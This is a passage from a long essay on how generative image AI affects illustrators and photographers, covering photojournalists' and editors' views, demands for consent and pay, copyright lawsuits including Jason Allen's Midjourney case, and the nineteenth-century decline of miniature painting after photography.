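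The photographers held these views without believing that cameras are neutral. One of the six attacked the idea of the photographer as a fly on the wall, and another thought there were about as many truths as people. They spoke approvingly of Adam Ferguson's series *Migrantes*, in which Ferguson framed each picture and set the exposure but let the people in it decide when to take it. He gave up control of timing, which is supposed to be central to a photographer's skill, but he was still present among the people he photographed.

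Amnesty International used generated images to publicise police brutality at Colombia's 2021 protests, saying it wanted to protect the protesters' identities, and withdrew them after criticism. Juancho Torres, a Colombian photojournalist quoted by Falmouth University, said photographers had risked their lives to cover those protests: "I have a friend who lost an eye." He thought generated pictures lost both reality and the connection between journalists and people.

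The six Americans did see uses for generators. A generated picture could replace a photograph of a child that would otherwise stay online for her whole life. People whose history survives only in government or colonial archives could make images of their own side of it. Both uses require the viewer to know that the picture is not a photograph.

### What editors will print

News photo editors make a similar distinction. For *Generative Visual AI in News Organizations*, Thomson, Thomas and Matich interviewed 20 photo editors, or people in equivalent jobs, at 16 organisations in seven countries. Their greatest worry, according to Digital Content Next (2024), was that generated pictures could deceive people even when nobody meant them to. Media4Change's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is changing the world of images* reports that many of the editors thought such images had no place in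 news reports and could not replace photojournalists. Two-thirds said that colleagues feared for their jobs. That figure is second-hand and comes from people who commission photographs rather than take them.

For *A Rupture in Photojournalism Practices?*, Spaggiari and Gemini (2026) held semi-structured interviews with 15 photo editors, photojournalists and documentary photographers in Italy. They concluded that generated images may continue an older habit of illustrating the news rather than break with it, and that journalists should treat them as a separate medium with its own ethics and checks. Eldagsen, who makes generated images himself, takes a similar position.

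The rule protects photojournalists, perhaps at the expense of illustrators. Editors in the seven-country study thought generators could be useful for illustrations and ideas, and generated pictures that a newsroom classes as illustration compete with the work of its illustrators. The rule also doesn't protect photographers whose work nobody treats as a record. In RMIT University's *Australian media need generative AI policies to help navigate misinformation and disinformation*, one editor imagined having AI photograph things against a white background so that staff photographers could do more creative projects. The editor said those simple jobs are "sometimes" a headache, but a freelancer who depends on them for income would see them differently.

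The same three researchers later questioned how new the danger is. According to QUT (2025), they think generated pictures mislead people because of the shortcuts people take in looking at any image, and that the authority of news photographs has always relied on readers not being too critical. If so, generators have exposed an existing weakness in photography's standing as evidence. Photographers can accept this and still want people to believe them because they were present at the events they photographed.

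### Choosing among endless variants

In Fstoppers' *How AI Is Repricing a Photographer's Skills* (2026), Alvin Greis, a photographer living in Finland, argues that clients used to pay one fee for finding the subject, working the camera, and selecting and editing the pictures, so nobody could see what each part was worth. He says AI separates these jobs, which makes photographers who merely expose correctly unnecessary and those who know what the picture should be more valuable. In his view, the difficulty used to come before the image was made and now comes afterwards, in deciding which version is final.

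Greis acknowledges that photographers have always picked three or five good frames out of a thousand. Those frames were finite, but a generator can always produce another version, so the photographer has to decide when to stop. Eldagsen says that choosing from a generator's four suggestions works exactly like his collaboration with the Bangladeshi artist Tanvir Taolad, who for years has sent him five or ten variations on a motif, from which he picks one to develop. In an interview with Expanded.Art, Eldagsen compares the change in his role to a solo singer becoming a conductor.

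Greis and Eldagsen both think photographers will be better than amateurs at prompting image generators. Greis says that knowing how light, exposure and depth of field behave makes prompts more exact. Eldagsen counts up to twelve elements in a full prompt and estimates that three-quarters of them draw on a photographer's knowledge. Neither has tested the claim against the work of untrained users, and Eldagsen, who sells workshops, told Falmouth University that the generator Midjourney returns a slick picture however bad the prompt. Clients who are satisfied with a slick picture will not pay more for a photographer's skill.

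The best reason for calling it a lesser skill comes from Greis's own essay. A prompt describes a result in advance, he writes, whereas a photograph also depends on what happens in front of the camera, and the best thing in the frame is often something nobody planned. Photographers are good at choosing because they have spent their lives learning to recognise when a result is better than what they intended. They learned this by shooting, so the new job relies on a skill that it does little to maintain. It also removes most of what Pye called risk, because a person at a screen can ask for another version, while a photographer can't get back a missed moment.

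Eldagsen's account is the most telling evidence on this, because he has done both jobs for years and has every reason to praise the newer one. After two years of intensive work with generators, he admitted in RNZ's *The story behind the AI image that shocked the world* that he missed photography: "Life was always surprising me. Now I just sit at a desk!" He hadn't lost income by the change, and he had gained a great deal of recognition. In advertising, selecting good generated images may be a fair substitute for taking good photographs, at least for people who have already learned to shoot. It can't be one in documentary work, because a generated picture isn't a record of an event, however carefully it is selected.

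Greis expects machines to take over the camera too, by predicting where something will happen, finding the best vantage point and filming continuously. This is more awkward for documentary photographers, because pictures made that way would fully meet Eldagsen's definition, with real light from a real event, but without a photographer there. A photographer who cares only about the record should welcome them, but the six photographers Martinez and colleagues interviewed probably would not, because much of what they valued was their relationship with the people in the picture and answering for it afterwards.

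### Photographers who are not troubled

Many photographers use AI without a sense of loss, usually because they give it routine tasks. Nordahl's employer uses it to rename and archive files, and he doesn't let it make creative decisions. Christine Sonvilla, a wildlife photographer, uses it to remove noise, but sparingly, because the process is slow and she would rather be outdoors. Of 401 photographers surveyed by the photo-app company VSCO, 83 percent used AI in their work, though Digital Camera World's *Study shows 83% of photographers use AI* warns that this does not mean generative AI.

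PetaPixel's *Most Surveyed Photographers Use AI for Tedious Tasks, Not Creative Editing* (2026) describes a survey of 363 photographers by Retouch4me, which sells retouching software. The vast majority thought AI should assist without taking creative control. The company surveyed only photographers who already used AI or were open to its kind of tool, so even most photographers sympathetic to AI draw a line at creative decisions. The survey does not measure how many photographers are sympathetic.

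Others are untroubled because they see generators as an opportunity. For *Co-Creativity*, an Austrian master's thesis on commercial photography, Riepl (2024) interviewed seven professional photographers, then tried out a process that combined photography with generators on an invented client brief. Riepl concluded that the tools could offer new perspectives and save time, but raised questions about authenticity and the survival of traditional skills. Riepl aimed to write a guide to using generators, which may have steered the interviews towards their uses. Eldagsen says AI freed him from budgets, models and locations, much as early photography freed painters from having to produce likenesses. He fears far more for photojournalism than for advertising.

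A few photographers expect real photographs to gain value as generated ones multiply. Nordahl uses equipment that lets people trace what he has done to a picture, and he advises beginners to sell authenticity. Marc Graf, Sonvilla's partner and fellow wildlife photographer, wants a label reading "100% human made". He says that most of the effort in his fifteen-year career has gone into preparation, research and waiting, without knowing whether he would get a picture. A generator would spare him that work, but it would also take away the time spent waiting, when he gets the retreat from the human world that he values in photography.

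## The case that the wrong lies in consent and pay

Organisations that represent artists often say they object to the terms, not to generators as such. They complain that developers copied pictures without asking, crediting or paying the artists, and that clients and employers keep the money they save by not hiring. This complaint does not depend on craft loss. On this view, a company that trains a model on an amateur's sketches without asking her has wronged her, even if she still enjoys drawing as much as before.

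Molly Crabapple, an artist and writer in New York, calls training AI on copyrighted art "the greatest art heist in history" in CBS News' *AI artist Refik Anadol uses massive datasets and AI*, a television report from February 2026. She says thieves usually take a painting or two from a museum, whereas developers took billions of images, including hers, without consent, payment or credit. She wants museums, galleries and auction houses to stop buying or showing art made with AI trained on other artists' work in this way. Three years earlier, she told PBS that companies that used to commission beautiful book covers were now generating them, so their savings were already part of her complaint.

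AI companies answer that training is fair use, an American doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission, and that their software learns from pictures much as a person does. The comparison has some force, because every illustrator has learned from pictures she never paid for. But a student who learns from an illustrator becomes one more competitor after years of practice, and also has to earn a living. A model can serve all of that illustrator's clients at once for almost nothing. The objection to copying therefore depends heavily on what the copies are used for.

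### From ArtStation to *Brave New World?*

Artists first made this complaint together in large numbers in December 2022, after generated pictures began to appear on ArtStation, a website where concept artists and illustrators post their portfolios. Users posted the slogan "No to AI generated images" until it filled the site's front page. ArtStation did not ban generated pictures, but it introduced a tag that artists could use to mark their work as off limits for AI training. Since the slogan opposed the pictures themselves and the tag dealt only with training, the protest fits poorly with the view that artists object only to the lack of consent and pay.

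Illustrators' organisations were more careful to set conditions for supporting AI. Britain's Association of Illustrators barred pictures made with text-to-image software from its World Illustration Awards, and the Society of Illustrators in New York came to a similar conclusion. According to LBBOnline, they said they could not support AI until there were fair guidelines and its outputs no longer risked infringing copyright.

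In January 2026 the Association of Illustrators, the Association of Photographers, the Society of Authors, the Independent Society of Musicians and the actors' union Equity published *Brave New World?*, a report on generative AI and creators. The five bodies represent more than 80,000 people. According to *AI and Copyright*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, they want creators to decide whether developers may train on their work, and to be paid if they agree. Each sector would have its own licensing arrangements, worked out with unions and representative bodies. Developers would have to use only lawfully licensed works, disclose their training data and give creators a simple way to check whether their work is in it. The main demands do not include credit by name, but developers would have to explain whether an output relies on an identifiable style.

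Wiggin also reports that 99 percent of about 10,000 creators surveyed for the report said AI companies had scraped their work without consent. Most of them can't have known this for certain, since the organisations are still asking for tools that would let creators check. The figure therefore measures suspicion, which is reasonable for anyone who has posted pictures online for years. But the figure, like the report's figures on lost work, comes from organisations with a campaign to run.

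The anger is partly about competition. Rachel Hill, who runs the Association of Illustrators, complains in Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* that creators are "pushed into competition with systems built on their own intellectual property". Many workers have lost business to new machines, but few had unknowingly contributed their own work to building them.

### Consent, credit and compensation

Campaigners often shorten their demands to the "three Cs" of consent, credit and compensation. Monica Boța-Moisin coined the phrase in 2017, before current AI generators existed, to protect the cultural property of Indigenous peoples. Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) examined whether the three Cs suit people whose work trains AI in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*. They interviewed 20 professionals (seven artists or designers, six writers and seven programmers) for about an hour each.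 They recruited participants through personal contacts and the freelancing site Fiverr, and the average age was under 29, so the interviews provide little evidence about illustrators with thirty-year careers.

Almost everyone wanted developers to ask first, and to explain how they would use the work and how long they would keep it. The exceptions were employees who thought their company already owned what they made. But consent means little unless it is freely given, and Kyi and colleagues point out that a person who needs the job may be unable to refuse. People's willingness to consent can also change as the tools improve. A software engineer was fairly comfortable with training while the tools were weak, but said he would be much more reluctant if they learned enough from his code to threaten his job prospects.

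The researchers therefore recommend asking artists for consent again as the technology advances. They do not think a later refusal should oblige a developer to remove work from models it has already trained, so an artist who changes her mind can protect only what she makes next. Some artists prefer technical protection. Glaze, a program the researchers describe, alters a picture before the artist posts it so that a model trained on it does not learn the artist's style.

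Credit was the least popular of the three, although earlier research had found creative workers willing to give up some pay for attribution. Some of the 20 wanted recognition, but others refused it. A novelist thought she wasn't famous enough for her name to matter, and a software engineer thought the credit belonged to her employer. The designers worried about responsibility. One said he would be furious if a far-right group made images with a model trained on his work. An industrial designer cited the inventor of the Keurig coffee machine, who came to regret the waste it caused.

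A credit normally names the people who made the decisions in a work. An artist whose pictures helped to train a model made none of the decisions in its output, so her name on it could look like an endorsement. And when a model is trained on hundreds of millions of pictures, a viewer would learn almost nothing about any single image from a list of contributors. Credit makes most sense when a user has asked for a living artist's style by name, but that is also when the artist is most likely to want no connection with the result.

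All 20 participants wanted compensation. Many employees considered their salary enough while they stayed in the job, but wanted more if the company kept using their work after they left. Designers also distinguished between paid work and personal projects. One felt "a sense of detachment" from her commercial designs and didn't mind a model learning from them. Another didn't care about his work for clients but would be angry if a company profited from something he had made for himself. Kyi and colleagues conclude that money might not settle that grievance.

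Nobody in the study worked out what fair pay would come to. If a developer divided $100 million equally among 500 million training pictures, each picture would earn 20 cents, and an illustrator with a thousand pictures in the set would receive $200. That would acknowledge the artist's contribution, but it wouldn't replace one modest commission. The *CREAATIF Research Recommendations Report* calls for new ways to return AI revenue to the people whose work it came from, including paying artists a share of the income from generators. A share of income would do more for artists, but somebody would have to decide whose pictures had earned the money.

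### What artists thought fair in 2023

The best-known survey on these questions, *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest because its answers date from March to September 2023, when image generators were still crude. The 459 respondents all described themselves as artists. Roughly half came through social media, flyers, artists' groups and personal contacts, and the rest through a commercial survey panel.

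About 80 percent of respondents agreed that developers should have to disclose in detail which pictures they train on. Nearly 62 percent thought generators threatened art workers, 45 percent thought they were a positive development for art, and 22 percent thought both. If someone used a generator to make a picture recognisably in the respondent's style, 41 percent thought the respondent should own it, 39 percent the person who used the software, and 27 percent the developer. The survey asked about each owner separately, so respondents could agree with more than one.

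Its most quoted result concerns pay. Lovato and colleagues report that 51 percent of respondents did not need compensation and that what mattered to them was who profited. The first half of that statement is right, but the second goes too far, because the 51 percent combines four different answers:

| Answer to the question about fair compensation | Share |
|---|---|
| No need to profit, but for-profit companies shouldn't either | 22.8% |
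| Would donate the work for training | 17.6% |
| No need to profit, but nobody else should either | 5.8% |
| No need to profit | 4.7% |

Only the two answers that mention other people's profit, about 29 percent in total, support the claim about who profits. Respondents who would donate their work, or who didn't need to profit, set no condition about other people profiting. Another 37 percent wanted a fee or a share of the profits.

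This differs sharply from the interviews, in which all 20 people wanted to be paid. The difference is probably because Kyi and colleagues spoke only to people who earned money from their work, while Lovato and colleagues accepted anyone over 18 who identified as an artist. A hobbyist gives up little by waiving a fee. Still, only 9 percent of answers rejected all the terms on offer, which is good evidence that most artists in 2023 could imagine a fair arrangement. The survey question did push them that way, since it asked what would be fair in exchange for training, not whether they wanted the generator to exist.

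### The lawsuits

American courts have not yet decided whether the makers of image generators needed artists' permission. In January 2023 a group of artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in the first copyright class action against image-generation companies. They later added Runway. The case, Andersen v. Stability AI, now consists of copyright claims against all four companies and claims against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, which covers trademarks and false endorsement.

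The artists' lawsuit is moving slowly. *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), from the AI copyright case tracker PayAuthors, reports that the judge agreed in September 2026 to a second postponement that year, at the artists' request. On 29 September 2027 he will hear argument on whether the named artists can represent everyone in their position and whether either side should win without a trial. The case has no trial date. By the hearing, the artists will have waited more than four and a half years, while clients have been able to use the software.

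Courts will probably decide the matter on fair use. *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, describes the critical question as whether models promote new expression or substitute for the works they were trained on by making protected expression available. That question is narrower than the artists' complaint, because an illustrator can lose a commission to a generated poster that reproduces nothing she drew, and a court may not count that as substitution.

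Style is another gap, because copyright does not generally protect a style or look. EVOX Productions is suing several companies over about 104,000 car photographs, and in October 2026 Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt asked the court to dismiss the case. According to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), they argue that training was fair use, that EVOX sued too late, and that the outputs copy only a photographic "look". The law therefore gives Karla Ortiz less support for her distress at seeing pictures in her own style than for a complaint that someone copied her files, though the imitation may well hurt more.

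Judges have also dismissed some claims about credit. American law sometimes forbids removing copyright management information, such as the owner's name, from a work. A judge dismissed a claim of this kind by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, although AI Law Wiki's *News April 26 2026* (2026) reports that Getty may amend it and that its core copyright claims are going ahead. A 3D artist's proposed class action against Meta over the removal of this information was also dismissed, but Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that the artist may try again.

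Large companies are suing too. Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal have sued Midjourney, and Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that they are opposing its attempt to narrow their claims. A win could establish that developers need the copyright owner's permission. The studio owns the copyright in a film character, so a salaried concept artist who designed one would have no right to refuse or to be paid for that use.

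### British copyright policy

British artists have been arguing about what the law should be. The government's preferred plan, announced in December 2024, would have let developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. ArtStation's tag is also an opt-out, and both have the same weakness, because an illustrator can mark the pictures in her own portfolio but not the copy on a client's website or one that a fan reposted.

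The opt-out plan was unpopular in the public consultation, which drew 11,514 responses. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) reports that 88 percent of those who replied through the government's online portal wanted licensing as the general rule, and 3 percent supported the opt-out. The respondents were self-selected, so these figures reflect the views of people who cared enough to reply. Beeban Kidron, a filmmaker and member of the House of Lords, had already tried and failed to add stronger protection for copyright owners to a data bill. In her foreword to *Brave New World?*, she accuses the government of presiding over "one of the greatest acts of theft in modern history".

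The Freelance's *Tell your MP now about the Brave New World of 'AI'* urged readers to send the report to their MPs before the government published its own study of AI and the creative industries, due on 18 March 2026. The Association of Illustrators has also treated the Prime Minister's resignation as an opportunity. Its *AI and the Future of Illustration*, a call for fresh evidence, asks illustrators about reduced fees, shorter deadlines, imitation of their style and unauthorised use, so that decision-makers understand what is happening. Licensing would directly address unauthorised use but would do much less about deadlines.

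### Generators trained on licensed pictures

If generative AI wronged artists only by using their work without consent or pay, they should not object to a generator whose makers had licensed every picture. Adobe Firefly is the best-known attempt to build one. The designers and visual artists whom Kyi and colleagues interviewed preferred tools like Firefly, trained on licensed or public-domain images. The source of the training images evidently matters to some people who use generators, which supports the consent view.

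Their preference also had a legal motive. Many of the 20 feared that using generated work would break copyright law, and some employers had told staff to use generators only for drafts. A designer who chooses Firefly to protect her client from a lawsuit may have no opinion about the photographers whose work is in its training set. The 20 were also choosing between generators, so their answers are a poor guide to the views of illustrators who won't use any.

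A licence is not quite the same as consent, either. A photographer who signed a stock library's contract in 2012 could not have had image generators in mind, and Kyi and colleagues argue that nobody can consent to uses and technologies that don't yet exist. *Brave New World?* raises the related worry that powerful intermediaries will negotiate opaque deals and keep most of the money. So a company can license every picture used to train its generator and still leave the people who made them feeling robbed. The photographer Sarah Kleiner and the author Douglas Lyon are suing Adobe over training on copyrighted works, though their lawsuit may not concern Firefly.

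A fairer test would be to ask each artist directly, as Porquet and colleagues did in New York. Two illustrators refused because they found the prospect too confronting, so they can't have been objecting to theft, but two people are too few to settle the question.

Refik Anadol, the subject of the CBS report, says he has used only "ethically sourced" data since 2020 and always begins with permission. The critic Jerry Saltz nevertheless called Anadol's installation at the Museum of Modern Art a "half-million-dollar screensaver". Permission doesn't make a picture good, and Saltz would presumably have been just as bored if every artist in the museum's collection had consented.

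Kyi and colleagues list several harms they think AI rules cannot address, including lost work, less original output and a loss of respect for the craft. One product designer was "really scared" that people would think they could be designers because they could make some graphics with AI. People will think so whether or not the developer paid for its training pictures. Clients also save about as much by replacing an illustrator with a licensed generator as with an unlicensed one.

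One defence of the consent view is that consent would have more effect if artists could refuse together. Developers would then have to bargain with them, and the price of a generated picture might rise enough to save some commissions. One illustrator's refusal has almost no effect on a developer, since she supplied a tiny part of the training set. Kyi and colleagues suggest collective or representative consent for this reason, but note that freelancers who bargain as a group generally break competition law. On this version of the view, artists lack bargaining power, and copyright reform alone wouldn't give them much of it.

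Artists' frequent talk of theft may also be a poor guide to what troubles them most. Kyi and colleagues think that copyright supplies the legal grounds for a deeper wish to protect careers from harm. A court can hear a claim that someone copied a picture, but not a claim that twenty years of practice no longer count for much, so artists have good reason to complain about consent even when something else hurts more. In its press release *Brave New World?* (2026), the Association of Photographers denies asking for protectionism and calls for AI that works with creators. Its chief executive, Isabelle Doran, says there that generative AI is taking away "the heart and soul of what it means to be a photographer" and crushing photographers' livelihoods. A licence fee might restore a little of their livelihoods, but it would probably not make up for the first loss.

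## The case that generators are another artist's tool

Some artists deny that they have lost the most important part of their work. They say that craft has always changed with its tools, and that the skill now lies in directing the software, choosing and combining its results, and correcting errors. Pye treated risk in workmanship as a matter of degree, which gives them some support. An illustrator who already draws on a tablet can't easily explain why the next labour-saving tool should end craft.

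*Roadmap to Quantum Aesthetics* (2026) defends a version of this view in which language becomes an artistic material and authorship lies in articulating a concept rather than making the image by hand. That leaves Ted Chiang's point about small choices unanswered. A better reply is that his complaint applies to short prompts. Someone who rejects two hundred results, repaints a hand, regenerates the sky and pastes in a photograph has made many small choices. By this argument, the amount of craft in a generated picture depends on how the person worked, as it does with a photograph. Some Chinese digital painters already mix generated material with their own painting, and in a survey by Adobe, which sells generators, many creators welcomed them.

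Artists who used machine learning before the public had generators tended to agree. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI and the Arts* reports that they compared their work to the computer art of the 1960s and 1970s. Many saw the software as a "step change" from past tools, but most thought the relationship between artist and medium was essentially the same. Caramiaux and Fdili Alaoui (2022) interviewed five internationally known artists who treated algorithms and data as materials to craft and used the software's unpredictability. Those artists worked on the models themselves. It is harder to say whether someone typing prompts into a finished product, as the man in the best-known case did 624 times, is doing the same kind of thing.

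### Jason Allen's blue ribbon

Jason Allen ran a tabletop game company in Colorado and commissioned artists for it. In 2022 he tried image generators to see how they compared with the people he hired. According to Roose (2022), in *An A.I.-Generated Picture Won an Art Prize. Artists Aren't Happy*, he became obsessed and made hundreds of images with Midjourney. He had a local shop print one on canvas and entered it in the Colorado State Fair's contest for emerging digital artists. *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* shows women in elaborate gowns gazing through a large round opening at a sunlit city, and Hyperallergic's *AI Beats Out Human Artists at Art Competition* says it could have hung in the Paris Salon. The picture won a blue ribbon and $300. CORDIS's *AI Won an Art Contest* (2022) reports that Allen spent about 80 hours on it and competed against ten other entrants.

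Allen had entered as "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney", and the rules allowed any artistic practice that used digital technology. The fair's spokeswoman told Roose that neither judge knew Midjourney was an AI program, but that both later said they would have given him the prize anyway. The fair has since required entrants to disclose any use of AI, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With A.I. Won a State Fair Last Year*.

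When Allen posted his ribbon online, one Twitter user wrote that people were watching "the death of artistry". Others defended him, saying that Midjourney was no different from Photoshop and that a prize-winning prompt still took human creativity. Smithsonian magazine quotes the cartoonist Matt Bors as saying that to illustrators "it feels like you've eliminated the need to hire the illustrator". The digital artist RJ Palmer had already argued that generators differ from earlier tools because developers train them on the work of living artists, whose jobs the generators then threaten.

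Allen replied that artists should be angry with companies that replace them, not with individuals who use the software. In Westword's *Digital Artwork That Won State Fair Award Is Causing Nationwide Controversy*, he said that if corporations pass over an artist to save money, "that's on them". The defence is awkward because he had come to Midjourney as an employer of artists. He also told Roose, "Art is dead, dude. It's over. A.I. won. Humans lost." That is hard to reconcile with the view that Midjourney was only his tool, since a human would then have won the ribbon.

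### Instructions to a commissioned artist

Allen applied to register the copyright in September 2022, and the Copyright Office refused because he would not exclude the part that Midjourney had made. He sued in 2024, and the case was still pending in May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how he worked. He entered prompts at least 624 times, received four candidate images each time, picked one and asked for variations on it. He then fixed flaws in Photoshop and enlarged the result with other software. He wouldn't disclose the prompts, because doing so might be like explaining a magic trick.

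The Office compares prompts to instructions for a commissioned artist. A collector who gives general directions and turns down several attempts before accepting one has not painted the picture. As evidence, the brief cites a Midjourney prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears in front of a rainbow, which produced four quite different bunnies, several with high ears and one with an ear missing. The Office also found no sign that Allen's first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the last. Each time, he could accept the whole image or try again.

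Allen answers that the Office has a double standard, because photographers get copyright even when chance plays a part, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* explains. The Office replies with an 1884 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the photographer Napoleon Sarony's copyright. Sarony had posed his sitter, chosen the costume and arranged the light, so the picture reflected his decisions. Allen's lawyers cited an article claiming that assistants had staged the scene and operated the camera, which the Office calls irrelevant because the Court did not consider it. Even if the claim is legally irrelevant, it supports the wider argument that generators are tools. If it is true, American law's model of a photographer-author since 1884 has been a man who mainly directed other people.

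American copyright law takes no account of effort or expertise, so the Copyright Office was not judging Allen's skill. It accepted that his Photoshop changes added some authorship. But its point about control applies outside the law too, because people show skill with a tool when they can get the result they intended. Allen's 624 attempts show persistence but are poor evidence of control.

The software has also changed. The Office says in a footnote that the case does not concern models released from early 2025 onwards, which let users revise an image in plain English. Users of these models can change a figure's hat and keep the face, which is much closer to what an art director or retoucher does. The claim that directing a generator is a skill is therefore more plausible in late 2026 than when Allen won.

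It is still hard to tell how much practice improves a person's use of image generators. *reComposer* (2026), a paper proposing a new interface, includes interviews with people who use them. Some used early results to discover what they wanted, much as Christoph Niemann describes finding ideas while drawing. But almost all were unsure of their prompting strategy. Many asked a separate language model to write the prompt, and still often threw away the result and started again. One interviewee, a former graphic designer, teaches classes in the subject, which suggests that some of the skill can be taught. Gregor, in *Being Creative with a Non-Human*, describes spending seven months experimenting with generators to make pieces for an exhibition at a regional gallery. Skill could develop over that time, but nobody has shown that ten years of practice improves a person's work with a generator as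 it does their drawing.

### Identity among AI artists

Generators do not simply take professional identity away, since some artists have built one around them. For *Constructing Professional Identities in the Age of AI*, Wittig, Eckhardt and Finze (2026) interviewed 22 AI artists in visual art, audiovisual production and music. The artists saw themselves as innovators and placed their work within new communities of AI artists. They described their job as orchestration and experimentation rather than execution, and they had made the technology part of their creative identity.

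The study weakens the argument that generators destroy identity, but only to a limited extent. All 22 participants were already AI artists, so the study could not include people who tried the role and disliked it. The researchers also decided in advance which kinds of identity to look for, based on existing theories. A painter who chose to experiment with generators is also in a different position from an illustrator whose employer told her to use them.

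Artists with the longest experience of AI are less content. For *Artists on a Decade of AI Evolution*, Sanchez, Dzhimova and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people who had made art with machine learning before 2020. Nearly all the interviews took place in late 2024. The researchers had found 124 such artists, mainly through six online galleries, and written to 70. Artists of this generation often collected their own pictures, trained their own models and deliberately interfered with those models to get strange results.

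Many of the artists interviewed thought the newer models had narrowed what they could make. In eleven interviews, artists described a shift from glitchy, abstract images to predictable photorealism. In six they rejected it, one of them calling it "fidelity for the sake of fidelity", while three welcomed it. Seven found prompts restrictive. One said that the link between a word and an image is the interesting place to work, and that in current models it is "absolutely fixed".

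Another seven complained that they could no longer access the software's inner workings. Companies now run the models on their own servers, and the models are too large and expensive for an artist to train from scratch. One artist said of having a model on one's own machine, "I can misuse this model, I can hack this model". Terence Broad still managed to alter a copy of Stable Diffusion to stop it generating human bodies, then found that traces of famous supermodels remained. He used only the person's name as a prompt, and the skilled work was changing the model. His work, *Ghosts*, is about the best example of craft with a modern generator, but most people who use one never see the part he worked on.

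Eight artists said that chatbots now spared them technical chores, and one who used to spend 95 percent of the time on such problems could think about meaning instead. But two missed having to learn how everything worked, and one of them said "it was more fun when you had to code". Illustrators say similar things about drawing. The interviewers had designed some questions to bring out comparisons between early and current work, which may have encouraged nostalgia, but these artists had embraced AI.

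They have lost recognition too. A poet who writes with computer programs said people assume a chatbot does the work and take the poet for "a lazy person" trying to take jobs from real artists. An artist who has worked in editorial illustration said nobody "batted an eye" at AI tools three or four years earlier, but some people now refuse to work with the artist on ethical grounds. Two of the 30 were thinking of giving up machine learning altogether. Others continue with the tools they know. One still uses DeepDream, an image program from 2015, and another has worked for years on a graphics card with three gigabytes of memory.

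Sanchez and colleagues therefore support part of the tool view. The artists interviewed do practise a craft with machine learning, but they often describe the mass-market generators as worse tools for it. Most of the interviews took place before the editing controls of 2025, which have probably addressed some complaints about prompts. Those controls don't address the complaint that the companies keep the models to themselves.

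### Painters and the camera

People who defend generators usually compare them to the camera. Cedric Hohnstadt, an illustrator for thirty years, says in *Is AI Killing Illustration?* that photography frightened painters, who responded with Impressionism, Cubism and other new kinds of art and learned to live alongside it. Makridis, in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, writes that photography reduced demand for portrait painting, yet the arts adapted. Both are right that the arts adapted, but the people who painted small portraits for a living did much worse.

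Miniatures were small likenesses that people carried or gave as keepsakes, much as they later used photographs. Quennell's *The English Miniature* (1982) reports that the Royal Academy showed more than two hundred miniatures by some thirty artists in the first year of Queen Victoria's reign. The daguerreotype, a photograph on a silvered plate, arrived in 1839. By about 1845 the miniaturist Alfred Tidey was predicting his trade's decline.

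A year later, The Spectator's *Photographic Miniatures* argued that photography would never replace the best portrait painting, but was preferable to the "vulgar caricature" sold at the same price. A daguerreotype also captured in half a minute detail that the most accomplished miniaturist could not match in months. Illustrators and their clients now similarly predict that generators will replace cheap work but not the best work. The Spectator's forecast was fairly accurate about grand oil portraits but wrong about miniatures, which were rare at the Royal Academy by the late 1850s, according to Lester's *The Renaissance of Miniature Painting*. Quennell dates their loss of popular appeal to the 1860s.

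One Baltimore photographer claimed to make 5,500 likenesses a year, when few miniaturists managed more than a hundred. The figure comes from a collector's blog, *Miniatures and Photograph* (2007), and the photographer had reason to exaggerate, but a gap that large would explain why miniature painting collapsed so quickly. Many miniaturists ended up colouring photographs for a living, much as some illustrators now touch up generated pictures.

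Miniature painting did revive after miniaturists founded a society in 1896, and its successor shows about 700 works a year, some by painters who charge nearly £2,000 for a commission. But the revival came roughly forty years after the trade collapsed, and it helped few of the painters who had lost their sitters. Lester was writing for that society, so he had no reason to play down the revival.

The French poet and critic Charles Baudelaire made the most famous attack on photography in his review of the Salon of 1859, where he called it "art's most mortal enemy". He described it as a refuge for failed painters who lacked talent or were too lazy to finish their studies. He thought it should serve the arts and sciences, as printing and shorthand serve literature, by making exact records of things such as ruins and manuscripts, and should leave the imagination alone. He also sat for a photographic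 portrait a few years later (Mayer, 2015, *Baudelaire, a Skeptic, Shares His Photo*). Defenders of generators quote him as a man whom history proved wrong. Yet the documentary photographers who now resist generators base their argument on the role he gave photography, that of making a trustworthy record.

Photography took decades to gain acceptance as art, and photographers at first sought it by imitating painting. From about 1885, the pictorialists used soft focus, coloured prints and visible brushwork to show that a photograph could express feeling as well as record a fact. Several major museums eventually acquired photographs, and pictorialism lost favour after about 1915. Allen's picture, which resembles a nineteenth-century Salon painting, looks like a similar bid for respect. If the comparison holds, it is far too early to say what generated art will become, and critics who judge it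 by the pictures of 2022 may be repeating Baudelaire's mistake about photography.

The precedent is a poor guide to what will happen to illustrators, though. Palmer's complaint points to one difference, since nobody needed a painter's work to build a camera. A defender can reply that this is a matter of consent, and that a generator trained only on licensed pictures would still be a tool. That is true, but it means artists who object to the training are not repeating an old fear of machines.

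Photography also created a trade that displaced painters could enter. Artweb's *Portrait Miniatures* says that many artists at the cheaper end of the market became photographers. The work took training. Photographers had to manage the chemistry, and The Spectator was already praising their experience in placing sitters and arranging drapery. A sitter could not take the picture at home, whereas a client can use a generator without hiring an operator.

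Hohnstadt has some evidence on the other side. Four clients came to him in one year after failing to get what they wanted from AI. He blames such failures partly on characters that change from page to page and software that can't make small revisions. Developers have since reduced both problems. He also accepts that the camera replaced the traditional portrait painter, and that generators will hurt young illustrators most.

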